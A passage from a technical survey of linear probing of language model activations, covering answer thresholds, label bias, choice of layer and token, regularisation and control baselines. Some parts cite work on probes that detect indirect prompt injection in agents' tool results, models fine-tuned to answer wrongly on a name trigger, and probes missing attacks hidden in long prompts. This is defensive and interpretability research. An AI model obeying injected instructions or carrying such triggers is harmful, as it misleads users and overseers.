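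The evidence suggests that the constant YES does not come from the training that makes models agreeable to users. The 0.6B base model, which had not yet had that training, also answered YES nearly every time, with margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4B base model's margins were already close to centred.

### Controls for plausible conclusions and the maze task

A probe might do well on the logic task without using the premises, because a false conclusion can sound implausible on its own. Villuri and colleagues tested this with two more probes, one for prompts without premises and one for prompts with the premises of a different argument. These probes had AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.828, compared with 0.962 for the ordinary prompts. Much of the signal therefore comes from the conclusion alone.

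The result depends on how the researchers made the conclusion false. When they negated it, the probe without premises still scored 0.933, so those cases are weak evidence of reasoning. When they swapped the roles of two terms, which keeps the words the same, that probe scored only 0.592, while the probe with premises scored 0.915. The evidence that the model checks conclusions against premises comes mainly from the role swaps, and there were few of them.

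The maze task is designed to remove the shortcut. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the stated position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

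Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Villuri and colleagues interpret this to mean that the information is absent, although a linear probe can't rule out information in a non-linear form. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

The results on short mazes support the paper's main conclusion less well than those on the logic task. The researchers argue that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits and that the threshold conceals it. On the logic task, the AUROC of the 0.6B model's margin is 83% of the way from chance to the probe's. On short mazes, which control better for shortcuts, it is only 43% of the way, and its value of 0.587 is so low that a better threshold could recover little. The 1.7B model fits the threshold explanation better.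 Its margin had an AUROC of 0.799 on the maze task, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

All of these tasks are synthetic and in English, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters. The results also apply only to one-word verdicts. When the models wrote their own conclusions, features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

### Label bias in prompted classification

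Researchers knew about badly placed thresholds well before they linked them to probes. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. With four worked examples in the prompt, changing only their order could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%.

They traced this instability to three biases. The model favoured the label that was most common among the worked examples, the label that came last, and words that are common in its training text. These biases usually caused a simple shift in the output. With one prompt, the model answered "positive" too often at the normal probability threshold of 50%, but would have been 94% accurate with a threshold of 68%.

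Worked examples may therefore not always correct the threshold. They centred it in the logic task, but a different selection or order of examples could move it away from the centre.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the bias by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave this input a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the meaningless input. With two labels, this amounts to moving the threshold to the margin for "N/A", which here is ln(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48.

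The method failed on the logic task, raising accuracy only to 55.9%. It failed because different meaningless inputs gave estimates up to two standard deviations apart. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, mentions a similar weakness in tasks with multi-sentence inputs. *Batch Calibration* (2023) avoids the problem by estimating the bias from a batch of real inputs.

Methods that balance the model's answers can fail when one class is more common than the other, a limitation that *Beyond Prompting* (2022) points out for one such correction. If 90% of conclusions were valid, a threshold at the median margin would still make half the answers NO, so at least 40% of all answers would be wrong.

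The bias persists in newer models. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters and corrected for the bias by subtracting each label's average log-probability on 100 balanced calibration questions. On reading comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version rose only from 86.6% to 88.7%, so before the correction the base model looked much worse than it was. When a correction was applied to a different prompt format, it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases.

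*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds extreme preferences for one answer even in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Some of these models favour yes and others favour no.

Some early probe studies had already allowed for a bad threshold. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* adjusted the model's predictions so that each answer came up half the time before comparing them with probes. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) concluded that probes are often more accurate than a model's answers because the probes' confidence is better calibrated, not because they are confidently right more often. On one set of factual claims, the model GPT-J was 50.4% accurate and the probe 71.0%. A bad threshold could produce such a gap, but accuracy alone can't show whether it did.

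### When the direction is wrong too

Correcting the threshold shifts the model's decision boundary without changing its orientation. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) tests whether this is enough. It compares several output corrections with a classifier that assigns each final activation to the class with the nearest average activation. With two classes, this classifier is linear, and its direction is the difference between the class averages. Using 16 labelled examples per class, it scored about 20% higher than the strongest alternative across ten text-classification datasets and six models, the most recent being Llama 3 8B. So the good alignment of Qwen3-4B on the logic task doesn't hold for every model and task.

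Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, also attribute the gap between probe and model accuracy to misalignment. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than their two main models, while on tests of academic knowledge the difference was at most 3.4 points. They found that the directions that predict the right answer differ from those that predict the model's choice. Adjusting the activations to align the two raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. They didn't compare their method with a corrected threshold, only with other ways of steering or decoding the model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required access to the activations.

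Rankings that are worse than chance are the clearest evidence against a pure threshold explanation, since moving a threshold never changes a ranking. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every model. The margin's AUROC was only about 0.71 for OLMo 2 7B and about 0.27 for Apertus 1.5 8B, so the Apertus ranking was mostly backwards. Both models almost always answered "False", which on its own looks like a simple threshold problem.

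Laubrock then trained probes on the same kind of statement without the "not" and applied them to the negated ones. In these two models, the probes also ranked the negated statements backwards. This suggests that the probes' direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the negation, though Laubrock didn't check whether the models' answers followed that direction statement by statement. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised the margin's AUROC to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and to 1 in Apertus. The margins of the base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already ranked the negated statements perfectly.

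## How to fit a single direction

A probe's direction has to be fitted, unlike the answer margin's. A researcher collects labelled examples, chooses which token and layer to take activations from, fits the weights, and tests the result on examples unlike the training ones. A poor choice at any step can shift the AUROC by several hundredths, as much as many reported gaps between probes and full models.

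### Labelled examples

The two classes should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible, because a probe will use anything that separates them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) fitted probes on 113 classification datasets and found a flaw in one meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The probe fitted on this dataset scored punctuation highest when it was run over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Looking at a probe's top-scoring inputs is a quick test for a bad dataset.

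The labels can also be wrong. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three large language models differed from the label for 25% of the sentences. One sentence labelled grammatical was "An example of these substances be tobacco."

Automatic labelling can make "wrong" mean different things in different datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* used string matching to decide whether a model's answer was right, so it counted requests for clarification as wrong. Such requests were much more common on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, than on the training questions from TriviaQA.

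The same paper tested whether its balanced labels, which attach "True" or "False" to each answer, help a probe on new datasets. On PopQA, a probe for Gemma 2 2B had an AUROC of 0.653 with the balanced labels, compared with 0.541 with ordinary right/wrong labels. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.759 with the balanced labels and 0.769 with the ordinary ones. Across three models and two new datasets, the balanced labels did better in five of six cases. The two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

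A probe's training texts should come from the same source as the texts it will score. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes on true and false answers from a benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.943 on the benchmark for Qwen2.5 7B. When they applied the difference between the class averages to answers the model had written itself, the AUROC fell to 0.477, no better than guessing.

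When one class is very rare, using many examples of the other class can improve a probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares two ways of training a spam detector with at most ten spam emails. The first uses an equal number of ordinary emails, and the second uses 1,750 and gives the spam extra weight so that both classes count equally. The second method raised AUROC by 0.045 on average, and by 0.055 on a dataset about honesty, but the advantage almost vanished with 50 or more positive examples. Adding one or two spam emails written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated emails.

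### Token position and pooling

A 200-token prompt has 200 activations at each layer, but the probe should produce one score for the whole prompt. The simplest choice is to use only the activation at the last token. This works best when the prompt ends just before the model has to answer.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared token positions for detecting when an AI agent has just read a tool result, such as an email, that contains hidden malicious instructions. The signal was strongest around the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. After the agent had written its next tool call, probes still fitted the training data well but did worse on new kinds of attack. A good training score with a poor held-out score can therefore mean that the token is badly chosen.

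A direction fitted at one token position may not work at another. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* trained probes at the attached word "True" or "False" and then applied them to the last token of the answer. They still worked on Gemma, but were near chance on Llama 3.2 3B and not distinguishable from chance on Qwen2.5 3B.

The alternative to choosing a token is to pool over all of them. The mean-pooled score for a text with n tokens is

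score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b

A mean-pooled probe still uses a single direction, because averaging its scores across tokens gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Mean pooling suits properties that are spread through a text, such as its topic. It does badly when the evidence is in a few tokens of a long text, because the other tokens dilute it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a mean-pooled probe missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts.

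Taking the highest token score, max w·hⱼ, avoids the dilution and still uses one direction, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately and then applying w is a different method. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly and argue that individual coordinates have no special meaning, but Llorente-Saguer's harm directions used it and had AUROCs around 0.98.

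An attention probe learns which tokens to use:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

An attention probe has two directions, q and v. A token's projection onto q determines how much weight the token gets, and its projection onto v determines what the token contributes. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, using this method instead of probing only the last token raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.812 for hate speech but lowered it from 0.891 to 0.867 for recognising paraphrases.

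### The layer

Researchers usually fit a separate probe at every layer and compare them. The middle of the network is a reasonable first guess. Lee and colleagues tested three models on three datasets and found a mean AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer for each case. But the best layer can be far from the middle. For Dong and colleagues' task, it was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, though it was near the middle in GLM-5.2, at layer 38 of 78.

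Picking the layer with the highest AUROC causes selection bias. Each layer's measured AUROC is its true value plus random error, and the highest of many estimates is likely to have a positive error. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.023, as with 100 test cases per class. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.95. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller, but not zero.

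*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the best test score among 29 or 33 layers, with about 80 test examples per dataset. For an AUROC of 0.91, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.034, so the scores on the harder datasets may be noticeably too high. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they also picked the layer by its test score. They had over 20,000 test cases, which reduces the inflation, although the cases came from only 16 experimental settings.

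With plenty of data, the solution is to choose the layer on validation examples and then calculate the AUROC on a separate test set. Nested cross-validation does the same with less data:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate within the other four parts to choose the layer, and the strength of the penalty if there is one.
3. Refit the probe at that layer on all four parts and test it on the part set aside.
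4. Repeat with each of the five parts set aside in turn, and average the scores.

The test part never influences the choice of layer. Different rounds may choose different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than a single direction. Lee and colleagues found that this stricter method lowered their scores by at most 0.010. Their smallest dataset had over 4,000 examples, so the reduction could be much larger in a study with 80 test cases.

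Mallen and colleagues propose a different rule, the Earliest Informative Layer. It selects the first layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where all the AUROCs come from validation data of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956. A model with 0.93 at layer 10, 0.96 at layer 12 and 0.98 at layer 20 would get a probe at layer 12. If no layer qualifies, which can happen only when every layer is below chance, the rule selects the middle one.

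The rule is meant to find a probe that transfers. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Middle-layer probes trained on prompts with the name "Alice" tended to keep tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, while results from later layers were less predictable. The rule therefore favors an earlier layer, even if its probe is slightly less accurate on familiar data. Selection bias is still possible, so the reported AUROC must come from data that wasn't used to choose the layer.

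### The weights

The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference of class means has nothing to tune and works with few examples, but it ignores how the activations vary within each class.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the signal plus some noise, and the second coordinate is the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means gives the second no weight, even though subtracting it from the first would remove the noise completely.

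Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes this correction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together within a class. If the activations in both classes have a normal distribution with the same covariance, this is the best possible direction. The cost is the amount of data it needs. With 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse at all. Shrinkage helps by mixing the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

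Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + αs²I

where s² is the average variance of a coordinate, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the result is the difference of means again.

Logistic regression doesn't estimate the covariance. It finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)|w|²

where yᵢ is the label, 0 or 1, and pᵢ is the logistic function of w·hᵢ + b. The first part penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights.

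These three methods need labels, whereas contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs only pairs of opposite statements. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced it. For each question, the researcher makes one text that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no", and records both activations. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of being true that the probe gives to the two texts, CCS minimises the average of

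(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Before fitting, the researcher subtracts the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" activations, and does the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could minimise the loss by detecting which word the text ends with.

CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true". Reversing the signs of w and b turns each probability p into 1 − p, which leaves the loss unchanged if the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1. The same ambiguity affects a related method that takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Mallen and colleagues resolved it with labelled examples, reversing the direction if its AUROC was below 0.5. This step uses a little supervision, and it can make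 a random direction look good, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.2 becomes one with 0.8. They therefore also tested random directions after the same correction.

The best method depends on whether the test data resemble the training data. In the table, Lee and colleagues' scores are for held-out examples from the training dataset. Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions with "Alice" and tested on hard questions with "Bob", and their scores are the performance gap recovered.

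| Method | Mean AUROC, same dataset (Lee and colleagues) | Gap recovered, new context (Mallen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 | 69% |
| LDA (with shrinkage in the first column) | 0.920 | 60% |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 | 68% |

The difference of means does far worse than the other methods on familiar data but about as well as logistic regression in the new context. CCS recovered 54% when trained on the same easy "Alice" questions, but only 15% when trained on questions from both contexts. Logistic regression applied to both activations of each contrast pair recovered 75%, the most of any method in the study.

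Lee and colleagues also removed the difference of means from the activations, and detection fell to chance (0.499). This drop is expected because a linear probe has no signal to use once the class means are equal, so it doesn't establish their interpretation that the signal is mostly a shift along one direction. The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 shows that the other dimensions help, and as in the noise example above, they can do so without containing any signal themselves.

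### Regularisation

A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,097 adjustable numbers, the weights and b. If a researcher randomly labels 1,000 examples +1 or −1 and requires the probe's score to equal each label, the result is 1,000 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless some activations are duplicates or exact combinations of others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations contain the information. Even with 8,194 examples, twice the number of adjustable numbers, there is a 50% chance that a probe can separate random labels perfectly.

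Held-out data reveal the problem immediately. When Lee and colleagues trained probes on random labels, the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.500.

Real labels cause a milder form of the same problem. Once a direction separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty can always lower its loss by scaling up the weights. The penalty λ stops this growth and spreads the weight over more coordinates. As λ becomes very large, the direction approaches the difference of means. A moderate λ is a compromise between that direction and one that fits every training example.

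The size of the penalty can matter more than the choice of method. On instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues made the penalty 1,000 times stronger than a common default, which raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 at the last layer. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ for each dataset and chose the best on validation data, or by cross-validation when they had few examples.

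The penalty also depends on the scale of the coordinates, because a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight. Researchers therefore usually standardise each coordinate first, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Also removing the correlations between coordinates can make the probe less accurate. It lowered Lee and colleagues' AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, because it magnifies directions that are almost entirely noise.

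### Held-out groups

If ten prompts come from one template, a random split will probably put some in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then score well by detecting the template. Keeping all prompts from a template in the same set prevents this. Villuri and colleagues did the same with logical structures, holding out one at a time.

Dong and colleagues used data covering four sets of agent instructions, four task environments and six types of attack, which gave 92 usable combinations. They trained on eight combinations. Their strictest test used the 16 combinations in which the instructions, the environment and the attack were all new. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models.

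They also compared training and held-out scores to check whether the probe relied on shortcuts. With small training sets, the training AUROC rose quickly while the held-out AUROC lagged, which suggests that the probe was fitting peculiarities of the training combinations. The gap narrowed as they added data. For Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test.

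Aiersilan, by contrast, split the examples at random within each class. Three of the four datasets pair a true answer with a false one to each question, so the same question could appear in both the training and test data.

### Whether one direction is enough

A small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) can find patterns that no single direction captures, but in several comparisons it made almost no difference. When Lee and colleagues replaced logistic regression with an MLP at the best layer, the AUROC changed by at most 0.002 in all nine cases. An MLP from earlier work did worse than logistic regression, at 0.919 against 0.952. In Aiersilan's study, the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.010 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence, because an MLP had little chance to learn a complicated pattern from 280 training examples, and 80 test examples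 are too few to reliably detect a small improvement.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* used between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples per model and found that the MLP clearly outperformed the linear methods. The MLP's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.759 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.711 for LDA, the best linear method. The figures for Qwen2.5 3B were 0.732 and 0.632. Shrinkage didn't improve LDA, so a poor estimate of the covariance can't explain the gap.

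Part of the MLP's advantage may come from its own computation, however, because the balanced labels depend on whether the attached word matches the correctness of the answer. Suppose the activation had one coordinate for correctness (+1 or −1) and another for the attached word (+1 or −1). The label would depend on their product, and every weighted sum of the two would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. An MLP can compute the product itself. The linear probes did better than chance, though, so the models must have computed some of the match.

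The MLP didn't always transfer better. On PopQA with Qwen2.5 3B, its AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.672 for the difference of means, which had been close to useless on TriviaQA.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) shows more directly that an MLP's gains needn't come from the model. The paper tested whether CLIP, which matches images to text, represents spatial relations. An MLP probe on an early layer reached 0.214 on the paper's measure of spatial information. The same kind of MLP reached 0.218 without any CLIP activations, using only a record of which words the text contained. Logistic regression on that record reached 0.359.

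The largest reported gap is in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), where an attention probe predicted a language model's final answer with 88.0% accuracy and a linear probe with 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels had 28.2% accuracy, so the one trained on real labels hadn't simply learned the task by itself. But the attention and linear probes used the same learning rate, weight penalty and number of training passes, which may not suit both.

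#### Two linear probes on Gemma 2 9B

An appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how much such details can matter. It compares probes for Gemma 2 9B on public classification tasks, mostly about ethics, truthfulness and news topics. Attention probes had a median AUROC of about 0.975, while one linear probe had 0.944 and another only 0.814. The two linear probes therefore differed by 0.13, about four times the gap between the better one and the attention probes.

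The better linear probe, Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression, used the last token at layer 20, with the penalty strength chosen for each dataset. The weaker one averaged over all tokens at the model's middle layer, which is nearly the same depth. It was trained for 1,000 steps with fixed settings that the Gemini researchers had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters, and they blame these settings for its low score.

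Some evidence supports that explanation. A linear probe's loss has a single minimum, so a fully trained probe should reach it from any starting point. But picking the best of 100 random seeds instead of the median one raised this probe's AUROC by 0.014, which suggests training stopped too early.

The results for individual datasets suggest that pooling also played a part:

| Task | Mean over tokens, fixed settings | Last token, tuned penalty |
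|---|---|---|
| News: technology | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| News: entertainment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The weaker probe was slightly better at recognising these news topics, which individual words throughout a text can reveal. It failed on judgements that depend on how the parts of a text fit together, and the last token is more likely to contain the result of such a judgement. Since the two probes differ in both pooling and training, we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

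The attention probes' remaining advantage also has more than one possible cause, because they both learn which tokens to use and first pass each activation through a small MLP. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of 0.83. Kantamneni and colleagues' attention probe, which has no MLP, had 0.86, and the Gemini paper's version had 0.94. Learned pooling with one set of attention weights therefore accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.11 improvement on this task. The Gemini researchers suggest that the MLP accounts for the rest, although their probe also had ten sets of attention weights.

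## Checks that a probe's score comes from the task

A probe can score highly even if the model hasn't worked out the answer. The probe may have learned the task itself, from activations that only identify the words. The wording may give the label away, or the test set may contain near-copies of training examples. Sometimes researchers compute the labels from visible features of the text, and the probe picks up those features. Each problem needs its own check, because a probe can pass one check and fail another.

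*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of check matters. Its probes sort descriptions into ten emotions, so guessing gives 10% accuracy:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word statistics, without a language model | 54.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe is 53 points better than the shuffled-label probe but only 9 points better than word statistics. Shuffling the labels can reveal a faulty evaluation, such as one that trains on test data. It can't show whether the probe relies on surface cues, because it breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the input, including those cues.

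### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels can't show how well a probe memorises, because nothing it memorises helps with new examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed random labels for which memorising does help. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

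They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can also memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a lot, but it has 45 directions, and a yes/no probe with a single direction can memorise much less.

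Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is best solved by pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make the method the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.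 A high control score can therefore come from the representation as well as from the probe.

A control task for a modern language model has to preserve whatever structure the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions succeed more often, but not which activations succeed at a given position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

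### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two versions, the online code, the sender proceeds in blocks:

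1. Send a small first block of labels without any compression.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block.
3. Retrain on everything sent and repeat until no labels are left.

With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the later labels and pᵢ is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label i. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels. One probe needs 100 examples before it can give each correct label a probability of 0.95, and until then it guesses. Its description length is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. A probe that needs 800 examples to become equally good takes about 815 bits.

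Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large MLP as the probe. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), which gives a negative selectivity. But the description length, which is the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

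This measure gives a good score to any regularity that is easy to learn, including a surface cue. If all the true statements and none of the false ones ended in a full stop, the labels would compress extremely well.

### Untrained networks

A further comparison shows how much of the score depends on the network's training. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Probes on the first layer still did well:

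| Task | Embeddings only | Random layers | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Named entities | 92.3% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |

Layers with random weights help because they mix information about neighbouring words into each vector, which the probe can learn to use. Training the layers adds only 2.1 points for part-of-speech tagging, but 7.5 points for semantic roles, which depend more on how the parts of a sentence fit together.

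### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples and labels as the probe, but using the text instead of the model's activations. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words or short phrases in a text and give more weight to rare ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline.

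*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies this kind of test to four well-known claims about what language models represent. Its measure uses the PGR formula, with the baseline's score as the floor and the best score possible from the full input as the ceiling.

Some claims held up well. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations. Garg's baseline, which used only short letter sequences from the place names, explained 61% of the variance for places around the world. For world and US places, the published probes still explained 63–77% of the variance that the baseline did not. For places in New York City, however, the baseline explained 33% of the variance and the probes explained 22% and 36%, so the probes may have picked up little more than borough names and street numbers.

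In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had 74% accuracy. A baseline that used who had placed each disc, but ignored the rule that discs get flipped, had 80%. When the labels instead described each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, a linear probe reached 99% and the same kind of baseline 81%. The model did track the flips, but the black and white labels didn't match how it represented the discs.

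Probes that detect a user's age, gender, education or social status were 94–98% accurate, and the text baseline was 92–98% accurate. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so these results can't show whether the model represents the attributes internally.

A baseline rules out only the cues that it can use. Word counts miss paraphrases, for example, so a probe might beat them just because the model represents ordinary meaning. A separate text encoder, a model that turns a text into one vector summarising its meaning, is a harder test. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a probe on Qwen2.5 3B explained 78% of the variance in scores for states of mind, compared with 44% for TF-IDF. But a probe on the text encoder BGE-large explained 79%. The language model's activations were clearly richer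 than word counts, but not richer than a general summary of the text. (Activations from a different language model can serve as a similar baseline.)

Villuri and colleagues report that the probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the logic task, compared with baselines of 0.642 for a text encoder and 0.759 for the word overlap between the conclusion and the premises. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.897 on 73 false conclusions made from almost exactly the same words as the true ones. Probes on the first few layers never exceeded 0.60, which also suggests that the model computes the signal instead of copying it from the input.

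Comparing probes with text classifiers is more informative when the test examples have misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat classifiers based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points on the three properties tested. An average over categories can hide exceptions. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes identified the type of each reasoning step better than text classifiers overall, but word counts did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because models phrase those steps in a standard way.

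### Splits by group

Comparing a split by group with a random split shows how much near-copies of training examples affect the score. Near-copies can raise or lower it. If a test statement has a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set, a probe that has memorised the topic will misclassify the test statement, which can push the AUROC below 0.5.

The researcher has to decide which examples to keep together when splitting the data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words. He put prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" in the same group, and tested each of the eight groups with a probe trained on the other seven. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on four base models,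 while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73.

### Labels built from surface features: the free-writing test

Villuri and colleagues tested one-word verdicts. They also asked models to write their own conclusions, as many studies of correctness probes do, and then trained a baseline on ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness.

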